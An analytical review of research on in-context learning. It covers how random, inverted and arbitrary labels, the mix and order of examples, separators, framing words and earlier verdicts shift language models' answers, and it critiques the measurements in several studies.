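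To see how much the shortcut contributed, Matsutani and colleagues scrambled the walk in the final question, which removes the information about the grid but still allows elimination. The Qwen3 models did almost as well, so most of their improvement probably came from elimination. Three closed models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, did clearly worse with the scrambled walk. When they chose one of the three remaining fruits, they picked the right one more often than the 33% expected from guessing, and their advantage grew with more examples. They had therefore learned from the examples to use the grid. Matsutani and colleagues didn't test the closed models with random answers, so it is still unknown how much wrong answers would lower their accuracy.

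## Can inverted labels reverse a model's judgements?

Inverted labels, unlike random ones, follow a rule that a model could adopt. Small models given a few examples usually adopt it only partly, but some recent models given hundreds of examples adopt it almost completely.

### The 2023 experiment

Wei and Zhou tested five families of models from OpenAI and Google on seven classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and spotting duplicate questions. Each prompt had 16 examples per class. On the six tasks with two labels, they inverted a growing share of the example labels, from none to all. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that adopted the inverted rule perfectly would score close to zero.

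Their best-known result is a fall in average accuracy from 90% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label inverted. In a blog post, Wei and Zhou report this fall for OpenAI's code-davinci-002, but in the paper they give the same figures for text-davinci-002, another large OpenAI model. We can work out roughly how many judgements the model reversed. If its accuracy with correct labels is a, and it reverses a share f of its judgements regardless of the item, its new accuracy is

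a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f.

With a at 90.3%, an accuracy of 22.5% corresponds to reversing about 84% of the judgements.

Small models barely changed their answers. The performance of the GPT-3 models, even the largest with 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. Wei and Zhou therefore grouped them all with the small models, which could lose their prior but not replace it with the inverted rule. Some later accounts misreport this, including Krishna Kumar's, which cites the experiment as showing that GPT-3 can eventually flip its labels. On two of the tasks, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing even with correct labels, so it had no reliable judgement to reverse.

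Wei and Zhou concluded that only large models can override the prior. The evidence on size is partly indirect, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of most of these models and the researchers had to assume their order. Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison, because they came in three sizes, from 8 to 540 billion parameters, and had the same training data. Accuracy in this family fell as low as 31%. The exception to the pattern was the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where inverted labels lowered the accuracy of small models too. Wei and Zhou couldn't explain this, but perhaps the models had a weaker prior about which sentences count as subjective or objective.

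### Labels with no meaning

A model could fail to follow inverted labels because it can't learn a rule from examples, or because it can't override the labels' usual meanings. Wei and Zhou separated these explanations by using the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning to override.

Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels became arbitrary. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models scored near chance and the largest scored well above it. On that task and on hate speech, code-davinci-002 exceeded 80% accuracy, while the two smaller models in its family scored at chance. Some medium-sized models could learn arbitrary labels but not inverted ones. On film reviews, text-curie-001 followed arbitrary labels up to 74 percentage points more often than inverted ones.

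When Wei and Zhou replaced every word in the inputs with another word, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost every task. The models had therefore been relying on what the text meant, and needed the examples only to match foo and bar to distinctions they could already make. Wei and Zhou also tested the models on lists of 16 numbers, labelled by whether a hidden weighted sum was above a threshold, a rule the models couldn't have learned in pretraining. The largest model in the code-davinci family beat guessing by 19 percentage points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. A standard statistical classifier did better than all of them.

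### A gradual change in the balance

Counting only final answers may make the effect of model size look more sudden than it is. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) measured the log-odds in favour of the answer that the examples called for in four Qwen3 base models. Each prompt contained twelve sentences with labels such as "animal" and "food", and they also tested each prompt with the two label words swapped.

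The examples and the meaning of the words favour the same answer when the labels are the usual ones, and opposite answers when the labels are exchanged. Half the sum of the log-odds in the two cases therefore estimates the influence of the examples, and half the difference estimates the influence of word meaning.

| Model size (parameters) | Log-odds, usual labels | Log-odds, exchanged labels | Influence of examples | Influence of word meaning |
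|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both influences grow with model size, but the examples' influence grows faster. In the smallest model, the two cancel out. In the second, the difference of 0.14 is too small to distinguish from zero. In the largest, the examples' influence is larger by 1.05, which is equivalent to giving the inverted answer a probability of about 0.74. If we looked only at which answer each model ranked first, a small shift past the balance point would appear to be a new ability to follow inverted labels, although little had changed inside the models.

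Arbitrary labels are easier for a model to follow than exchanged ones because they have no meaning that conflicts with the examples. In the same measurements, the 8-billion-parameter model favoured the demonstrated answer by 2.43 with foo and bar, more than twice as much as with exchanged labels.

### The effect of further training

Wei and Zhou also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Flan-PaLM was better at learning arbitrary labels, by 9.6 percentage points for the smallest model. But it was worse at following inverted ones, and its accuracy never fell below chance even when every label was inverted. Wei and Zhou concluded that instruction tuning improves learning from examples but strengthens the use of prior knowledge even more.

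This doesn't hold for every kind of instruction tuning. OpenAI's InstructGPT models had also been trained to follow instructions, and they showed the contrast between large and small models especially clearly. Gao and Gao found that Qwen3-4B's later training multiplied the influence of both examples and word meaning by about 2.5, so the model became more confident but the balance between the two stayed about the same. Flan-PaLM's training had used ordinary words as labels, with their usual meanings, which may be why it came to rely on those meanings.

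Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to correct this with more training. They took 22 classification datasets, dropped the instructions, and replaced the labels with symbols chosen at random from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. This removed most of the clues to the task, so the model had to work out the rule from the examples. The training included no inverted labels.

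They then tested Flan-PaLM on inverted labels in datasets it hadn't trained on, with four examples per class. This time they inverted the labels of the test items as well, so that following the examples counted as correct. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one. The models had started far below chance, and these large gains brought them roughly to chance on average. The models clearly followed the inverted rule only on some datasets. Symbol tuning also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts with meaningful labels by 6 to 7 points.

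Training on the inverted task itself is a more direct remedy. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested this with a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. It reports that prompting alone did very badly, while training the model's weights worked much better, especially when the training prompts also contained examples.

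### Eight small models and a measure that is always zero

Krishna Kumar's study tests eight models much smaller than PaLM, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight tasks and with up to eight examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy was 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled examples and 52.8% with eight that had inverted labels. Krishna Kumar concludes that inverted examples can't make models of this size adopt the inverted rule, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

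That rate can't support the conclusion, because it is zero by definition, even for a model that follows the inverted examples perfectly. The study also reports how often the answers match the inverted labels, which is a better measure.

For the film reviews in the SST-2 dataset, that share is 100 minus the accuracy. The table shows how accuracy changed as the number of inverted examples increased.

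| Model | No examples | 1 inverted | 2 inverted | 4 inverted | 8 inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 90.5 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

The base Llama model's accuracy ended well below chance, so it must have reversed many of its judgements. For the models near 50%, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether they were reversing judgements or guessing. All five models were still losing accuracy between four and eight examples, so the table doesn't show where the decline would have stopped. Wei and Zhou had used four times as many examples on tasks with two labels.

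Some low scores elsewhere in the study are weaker evidence of reversal. On hate speech, three models scored about 35% with inverted labels, but they had scored only 30% to 41% with no examples.

The tasks with more than two labels fit Krishna Kumar's conclusion better. For news articles, the inverted examples shifted each of four topics to the next one, so World became Sports and Sports became Business. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true topic for 43.9% of the articles and the shifted topic for 20.8%, which is less than the 25% expected from guessing. About a third of its answers matched neither. The examples seem to have disrupted the model's judgement without giving it a new rule, though a four-way shift is harder to learn than a swap. On one task, recognising duplicate questions, inverted examples raised the model's accuracy from 40.6% with no examples to 71.6% with eight, perhaps because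 they made the task or the answer format clearer.

### More examples, with and without reasoning

Other researchers have found that small models do learn inverted rules when they see more examples. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, up to 40 examples with consistently swapped class labels. The gap in accuracy between correct and swapped labels tended to grow with the number of examples. To check whether the model was learning the swapped labels or just making more errors, the paper also measured how well its answers matched them. That score rose steadily and had doubled after 40 examples.

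Wang and colleagues found that even models with about one billion parameters improved at an inverted task when they saw inverted examples. But it is easy to improve on this measure, because they compared each model with its own score without examples, and a model that knows the true answers will start with a very low score on an inverted task. A rise from 10% to 40% would count as a large gain even though the model still gave the ordinary answer most of the time.

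Examples can also include written-out reasoning. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 40 worked solutions with correct reasoning but a wrong final answer. In one task, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone, they swapped "yes" and "no". To follow these examples, a model has to work out the right answer and then state the opposite. Accuracy hardly changed with four or five such examples but fell sharply with more, and Yang and colleagues report that a model with 8 billion parameters began to flip its answers systematically.

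Yang and colleagues rightly see this as evidence against Wei and Zhou's claim that small models can't flip labels, but it doesn't show that the reasoning made the difference. Yang and colleagues' prompts also differed from Krishna Kumar's in the task and the number of examples, and the base Llama model of the same size had already begun to reverse its answers after eight examples with no reasoning.

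The researchers replaced the final answers to school mathematics problems and questions about dates with random ones, so the model had no rule to learn. Accuracy fell more slowly than on the coin task, but by 40 examples it was down by nearly half. They also tried keeping the right answers and corrupting the reasoning, for instance by swapping plus and minus signs. This halved accuracy on mathematics and dates at 40 examples but had little effect on the coin task, where the model could apparently still learn from the correct answers.

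### Hundreds of inverted examples in current models

The clearest evidence on recent models comes from *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone, November 2026). The researchers asked five commercial or openly available models to predict the properties of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Three were language models, and two were decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of labels instead of writing text. Each prompt contained 120 to 328 labelled peptides, depending on the task, except in one condition where the researchers removed the examples. In another condition, they made every label wrong by a consistent rule.

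Their score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1. For each class, it combines how often the model is right when it chooses that class and what share of the class's members it finds. It then averages the results over the classes. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Task | Correct labels | No examples | Inverted or shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface activity | 0.762 | 0.291 | 0.223 |
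| Forming beta-sheets | 0.781 | 0.546 | 0.176 |
| Self-assembly | 0.857 | 0.696 | 0.164 |
| Activity against breast cancer | 0.538 | 0.235 | 0.131 |
| Activity against lung cancer | 0.389 | 0.306 | 0.220 |

Models performed worse with wrongly labelled examples than with unlabelled ones in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and task. All three exceptions came from the two decision models on the cancer tasks, which had three classes. A model that used the examples only to learn what peptides look like would not do worse with wrong labels than with none, so the models must generally have used the labels.

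GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest single drop, 0.693 on self-assembly, but that doesn't make it the most responsive to labels. As Zhao and colleagues point out, all the models scored about 0.2 with wrong labels, so the size of the drop mostly depends on how well a model did with correct ones. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 0.164 with wrong labels is more informative. Tossing a coin for each peptide would give about 0.48. We can calculate from the model's results with correct labels that reversing every one of those judgements would give about 0.12, so GPT-6.1 Sol came close to complete reversal.

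The model had almost no useful prior on the surface-activity task. It scored 0.291 without examples, close to the 0.270 it would get by calling every peptide active. Wrong labels could hardly make that score worse, so the small difference between the last two columns does not mean that the model ignored the labels.

The surface-activity data were also too recent to have been in the models' training data. In Zhao and colleagues' results, inverted labels lowered all five models' scores less on this task than on the other two tasks with two classes. For those two tasks, this conflicts with their suggestion that wrong labels hurt more on surface activity than on older datasets because the models may partly remember the older ones. Removing the examples did hurt four of the five models more on the new data, as we would expect if they had no earlier knowledge of it.

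### When following inverted labels is a mistake

Suppose a support team uses "Positive" for reviews that contain a complaint. Its examples label "Works perfectly" as Negative, and the team wants the model to follow them. Another team uses the words in the usual way, but a spreadsheet error has swapped its labels, and it wants the model to ignore the mistake. If both teams send identical prompts that don't explain the labels, no model can give both teams the labels they want.

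Wei and Zhou treat following inverted labels as an ability, and Wei, Hou and colleagues trained models to do more of it. *Overthinking the Truth* treats nearly the same behaviour as an error, in which the model repeats false information from its context. Work on models that take images offers a clearer case. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses pictures that conflict with the answer a model's training would favour. The examples were correct and the prior was wrong, so overriding the prior was an improvement. Accuracy rose with more examples, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples.

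Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, describe the sensitivity of large models as a weakness and offer a mathematical explanation. They analyse a very simple network that predicts a number from example pairs, and represent its size by the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. The best small network keeps only the directions in which the inputs vary most. A larger one also uses less important directions, so random errors in the examples can affect its prediction through those too. This plausibly explains why large models would be more sensitive to random labels. It explains less about inverted labels, because a consistent inversion is a learnable pattern rather than random error.

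Instructions can determine whether a model should follow inverted labels, and they differed greatly between the main experiments. Krishna Kumar told the model to classify the sentiment of film reviews as positive or negative, then gave it examples with inverted labels. A model that gave the true answer was therefore following the instruction. Zhao and colleagues told their language models to use general knowledge but to prefer patterns supported by the examples, so models that reversed their predictions were also following instructions. Kossen and colleagues tested the effect of instructions directly and found that some made models better at following inverted labels, on tasks including hate speech and financial news. Differences in instructions may therefore explain part of the gap between Krishna Kumar's results and those on peptides, in addition to the newer models and the far greater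 number of examples.

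## How do the mix, order and presentation of examples bias answers?

Examples can bias a model's answers even if the model learns no rule from them. It may favour a label because that label appears often or last in the examples, or because it tends to produce that word anyway. The punctuation between examples and the word that introduces an earlier answer can also affect the model's answers.

### Three biases in GPT-3

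In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Changing only the order of four examples could raise the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4%. The researchers traced this instability to three biases.

Majority-label bias is a preference for the answer that is most common in the examples. When most of the example reviews were positive, the model mostly answered Positive, although the test reviews were evenly split. When GPT-3 completed facts, such as where someone was born, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although a repeat was correct for only 24.7% of the questions. This bias can make one example worse than none. On a task with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the example's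 topic.

Recency bias is a preference for answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model answered Negative nearly 90% of the time, so the last label outweighed the majority.

Common-token bias is a model's tendency to choose words that are frequent in its pretraining text. On the 14-topic task, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two topics were equally common in the test.

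These biases typically push the probabilities for all items in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews, including many negative ones, a high probability of being positive. Its probabilities still separated positive from negative reviews well enough that raising the cutoff for a positive label from the usual 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate.

### Calibration step by step

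Finding the right dividing line normally takes labelled test items. Zhao and colleagues estimate it without any, by replacing the test item with content-free text such as "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive. Because "N/A" expresses no opinion, they treat the departure from 50% as the prompt's bias. To correct it, they divide each label's probability for a real item by its probability for "N/A".

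Suppose the same prompt gives a new review a probability of 0.55 for Positive.

| Step | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Weight (1 divided by that probability) | 1.62 | 2.62 |
| Probability for the review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Review's probability × weight | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The method subtracts the log-odds for "N/A" (0.48) from the log-odds for the review (0.20), which leaves −0.28 and changes the verdict from Positive to Negative. In practice, the researchers averaged the probabilities for three empty inputs.

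With four examples, calibration raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The 175-billion-parameter version already scored 93.6% on that task and gained little, but its accuracy at sorting news articles by topic rose from 61.0% to 85.9%.

Calibration treats any preference for one label on an empty input as an error. This suits a test in which the classes are equally common. But if 80% of a shop's reviews are positive, a model with no information about a review should lean towards Positive, and calibration would remove that lean.

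### The mix of labels in later models

Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, found majority-label bias in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the models judged medical images. The models predicted malignancy more often as the number of malignant skin lesions among the examples rose, in a nearly linear relationship. They also picked up separate rates for different groups of patients. When the examples showed more malignancy in one group of skin tones than in another, predictions for the two groups differed by up to about 30 percentage points. These shifts are useful when the examples reflect the real patients but harmful otherwise, so Xu and colleagues advise developers to match the examples to the patients.

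The bias may be weaker in more capable models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, reports smaller majority-label effects in the larger and instruction-tuned versions.

The mix of labels in the examples can also bias models used as judges. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. They kept the same 200 test answers and changed the four examples in the prompt. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 55.0% and 55.5% with two balanced sets of examples, 58.0% with one Yes and three Nos, and 86.0% with three Yeses and one No. A second dataset showed the same pattern, and there the judge accepted 83.0% with three Yeses and one No, while humans accepted 63.5%.

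Ahmad and colleagues conclude that skewed examples can inflate a judge's scores but not deflate them, within the range they tested. They suggest that the judge already leans towards Yes, so a few more examples labelled Yes change its answer to Yes in many borderline cases. Their data give this explanation little support, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than humans did in three of four comparisons. They tested only one mostly-Yes set and one mostly-No set, so the particular examples or their order could explain part of the difference. The mostly-Yes set also had a different mix of question types.

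Models may miss errors when most of the examples in a long history are correct. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) gave models 128 to 1,024 records of reasoning steps, between 66% and 95% of which were correct, and asked whether a new step was correct. In one comparison, few-shot prompting rejected only 42 of 104 wrong steps. The paper's method, which uses a separate predictor, rejected 93 of them with the same history, so the history contained useful information that the model didn't use with few-shot prompting. But without a balanced history for comparison, we can't tell how much the imbalance contributed to the missed errors.

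### Balanced examples can still fail

In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) gave five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters the same number of examples for each label. Three of the five were diffusion models, which fill in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When given eight examples labelled "circle" or "square", all five answered "circle" every time. Half the test items had each label, so accuracy alone would not distinguish this from random guessing.

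The choice of label words greatly affected the models' answers. Guo and Yuan tested ten pairs of opposites as labels for the same film reviews, changing nothing else. All five models did well with "strong" and "weak", but four of them nearly always answered "kind" when the labels were "kind" and "cruel".

This resembles common-token bias, but word frequency explains little of it. In the 14 cases where one label word was clearly more common in ordinary text, the model favoured the more common word in only seven. The model's preference without any examples was a better predictor, matching the favoured label in 33 of 45 cases.

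Contextual calibration repaired only 16 of 45 collapsed conditions. Guo and Yuan also tried batch calibration, which subtracts the average log-odds across a batch of test items. It rebalanced the answers in all 45 conditions, as expected when the batch is evenly split, because subtracting the average centres the log-odds on zero. It also restored accuracy in 36, which is more informative because it means the models had usually distinguished the items despite the bias.

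### Does the order still matter?

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples, two positive and two negative. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy on film reviews and others about 50%. Order often affected larger models less, but even the largest GPT-3 varied in its accuracy at spotting subjective sentences.

A good order for one model could be a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model and 51.6% with a smaller version of it. Lu and colleagues also compared patterns of labels, such as two positives followed by two negatives, and their ranking seemed random from model to model. If recency bias worked the same way in every model, the same patterns should have lowered accuracy in all of them. Most of the bad orders did produce answers skewed towards one label,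 but calibration raised accuracy and still left large differences between orders.

Guo and Yuan found an exception to recency bias. When they alternated the labels "ancient" and "modern", three models almost always answered "ancient", although the last example was labelled "modern". When they grouped the same examples by label, all five models mostly answered "modern".

The effect of order on accuracy is usually smaller in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-nano and open models with up to 27 billion parameters, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. These prompts had 8 to 28 examples and mostly different tasks from the 2021 experiments, so newer models may not be the only reason for the smaller effect. On one 14-topic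 task, however, the standard deviation across orders was 6.1 points for GPT-5-nano and 8.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Li and colleagues found a good order for the examples by trying many orders on a separate set of labelled items, and about 250 items were enough. But the order didn't transfer to other tasks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nine models averaged 18.8% with the best order for that dataset, 14.8% with a random order, and 14.5% with the best order for a different mathematics dataset.

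Adding examples may help if the labels are mixed. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports that randomly reordering the examples mattered much less in long prompts. But grouping them by label did more harm as prompts grew, and lowered accuracy by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples.

The position of the whole block of examples in the prompt also affects answers. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) compared four positions across ten open models and found that placing the examples earlier generally gave higher accuracy and steadier answers, though no position was best for every model and task.

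Changing the single character that separates examples can have a larger effect than changing their order. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In three open models, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". These gaps depend on the extremes, and GPT-4o averaged 69.3% overall. But its standard deviation across characters was 8.8 points, while Li and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 1.7 points across orders on the same test, with other models. Naming the separator in the prompt made models less sensitive to it and raised one Qwen model's score by 14.2 points.

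### Eight examples with the same label

In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu studied the extreme case of majority-label bias, in which every example has the same label. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters labelled short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as dog or cat. The table shows their accuracy on descriptions of dogs.

| Model | All eight examples labelled "cat" | Balanced labels |
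|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

The scores near zero cover only the dogs, so they look more dramatic than they are. A model that always answered "cat" would score 50% across both classes. The basic design also had only ten test descriptions per class, so it is hard to know how far the exact percentages would apply to other material. But the effect was just as clear when Liu labelled every example "dog" and tested cats, and three of the models also showed it on sentiment, temperature and size.

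The result doesn't conflict with Min and colleagues' finding that random labels often do little harm, because a random set almost always contains both labels. When Liu put a single correct counterexample last among the eight examples, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, but putting it first had no effect. This order effect may also explain why Qwen3-8B scored 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight, which Liu takes as a sign of a threshold. If the one different label helps only when it comes late, the 42% may largely reflect its position.

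Liu also applied contextual calibration to Pythia-1B, which raised its accuracy on dogs from 0% to 60%. Liu describes the remaining 40 points as fixation that calibration can't remove. But the same model averaged only 56% with balanced labels in the main experiment, so calibration may have restored most of the lost accuracy.

Instruction-tuned models also showed the effect when Liu used plain prompts. The chat format reduced the gap between balanced and identical labels to 18 points in one Llama model and reversed it in a Qwen model.

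### Is fixation irrational?

Liu argues that these results contradict accounts of in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model weighs possible tasks by how well they fit the examples. The result with identical "cat" labels doesn't contradict those accounts, because a model that sees eight "cat" labels in a row could reasonably suspect that the answer is always "cat". If both labels were equally likely, the chance of such a run would be only 1 in 256. Liu accepts that identical labels are strong evidence for a constant answer.

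The argument therefore rests on another condition, in which the examples were labelled with the nonsense words foo, bar, vex, nit and orb. Four models gave these five words 42% to 67% of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu reasons that the nonsense words fit no sensible task, so a Bayesian learner should ignore them and go back to "dog". But a Bayesian learner could also conclude that the answers in this text are short nonsense words, which would give it little reason to expect "dog". The result is evidence only against a Bayesian model that considers only familiar, meaningful tasks.

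The low probability of "dog" is also weak evidence that the examples suppressed it. In a related test with four animals and no examples, three models gave the correct label a probability of at most 0.2% because nothing in the prompt called for a one-word answer. They still ranked the correct animal above the other three for 80% to 95% of the items. To tell whether nonsense labels overrode the models' judgement, we would need to know whether "dog" remained more likely than "cat".

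Liu further claims that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers, but the results show that leaving out a label makes it less likely without excluding it. Between 33% and 58% of the probability went to words outside the nonsense set. When the four-animal examples never used the label "dog", two of the three models still gave it probabilities of 0.35 and 0.41 for descriptions of dogs, compared with 0.56 and 0.82 when the labels were balanced.

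### What patching adds

Liu used activation patching to find where in Pythia-1B the identical labels had their effect. For each dog description, Liu ran the model once with balanced examples and once with all-"cat" examples, then copied the output of three attention layers from the balanced run into the all-"cat" run. Attention layers carry information from earlier parts of the text to the current position. Copying their output raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the balanced run. The patch recovered 98.4% of the difference when calculated item by item, with a 95% interval from 84% to 112%.

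The choice of layers mattered, since recovery averaged only 18% across all 560 possible sets of three layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was spread over more layers, and it took five to recover 89%.

Patching shows that these layers carry enough information to restore the balanced answer. It doesn't show that they alone cause the fixation, because the copied activity also includes any support for "dog" that came from the balanced examples. When Liu instead switched off the individual components that seemed to favour "cat" most strongly, the fixation remained.

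Liu also estimated what Llama-3.2-1B would answer if it stopped at each of its 16 layers. Around layers 9 to 11 it favoured "dog" almost every time, even with all-"cat" examples, but by layer 14 it never did. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would work out the right answer and then discard it. But Bayesian accounts describe the final answer, so they don't rule out a model recognising a dog and then answering "cat" because every example had that answer.

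### The word that introduces an answer

The way a prompt introduces an earlier answer can also change how much that answer influences the model. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) placed a false statement, such as "The answer is (B)", before each of 500 multiple-choice questions. They changed only the word in front of the statement and counted how often the model gave that wrong answer.

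| Model | No introduction | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 80.2% of the time when the false statement came after "Reference:". It answered 85.4% of the questions correctly without the false statement, so the questions it got wrong were usually ones it could have answered correctly.

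Introducing an answer with "Example:" had the most consistent effect, making every model much less likely to adopt it. The other introductions didn't need to sound authoritative to work. Llama adopted the false answer most often, 88.4% of the time, after the invented word "Zorple:". Ignoring an answer marked "Example:" is sensible, since an example would normally concern a different question or just show the format.

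Zhu and colleagues then nested "Reference:" and "Example:" to test whether the model was reacting to a keyword or to the role of the statement. In this run, GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 82.6% of the time after "Reference:" alone and 11.0% after "Example:" alone. The rate was 28.2% with a "Reference:" statement inside an "Example:", and 26.2% with the reverse arrangement. They conclude that the outer frame limits the influence of what is inside it, and that a simple keyword effect can't explain the results. But a model that adopted the wrong answer less often whenever it saw the word "Example" could produce both nested results.

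The effect also depends on whether the model can reuse the answer directly. When GPT-5.5 had to work through arithmetic problems, it never adopted the answer from a misleading earlier solution. Removing the option letters and asking for a short phrase reduced adoption to 15.2% when the misleading example had no introduction, but adoption remained at 76.0% when the example was introduced with "Reference:".

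## Do verdicts on earlier items shift the next verdict?

When a model judges many items in one conversation, its verdict on one can depend on the others. In an assimilation effect, the new verdict moves towards the earlier ones, so an essay gets a better mark after a run of good marks. In a contrast effect, the new verdict moves away from the earlier ones, so the same essay gets a worse mark. Majority-label bias in few-shot prompts is a form of assimilation. Experiments on sequences of judgements more often point to contrast. The results of one large experiment point that way even though its author reported assimilation.

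### The AMEL experiment

In Temkit's study, AMEL (short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), twelve models answered three yes/no questions: whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each question had 21 test items, of which seven were clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. The models judged each item either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 exchanges about other items. The answers in those exchanges were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

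Temkit describes the models as following their own earlier pattern, but the models did not give the earlier verdicts. Temkit built the histories from a pool of clearly good and clearly bad items, each paired with the correct verdict. A history of mostly "no" verdicts therefore consists mostly of insecure code or abusive comments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the items.

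### Which way the answers moved

Temkit reports that the histories pulled answers towards their prevailing verdict, citing an average score of −0.054 (about five percentage points), but the paper defines a negative score as movement away from the history. After a mostly-"yes" history, the score is the change in the share of "yes" answers compared with a fresh conversation. After the other two kinds of history, it is the change in the share of "no" answers. The table converts everything to changes in the share of "yes" answers. Its last column comes from a statistical model that Temkit fitted to the scores.

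| History | Change in "yes", all items (points) | Change in "yes", borderline items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | +11.3 | +20.7 |
| Evenly split | +10.1 | +16.1 |
| 90% "yes" | +5.3 | +3.9 |

Other results in the paper agree with the definition. In fresh conversations, GPT-4.1 Nano always called the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard" inappropriate. After ten mostly-"no" verdicts, it always called the comment appropriate, which Temkit scores as −1. In code review, the same model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.13 without a history, and this probability rose after both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories. Its share of "no" answers changed by 30 points after evenly split histories, and this must have been a fall because "no" was already too common to rise that much.

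So every kind of history made "yes" more likely, by about nine points on average. The published average is smaller because it combines changes in "no" with changes in "yes". Compared with evenly split histories, those that were mostly "yes" lowered the share of "yes" by about five points, and those that were mostly "no" raised it by about one. This looks like a modest contrast effect on top of a general shift towards "yes".

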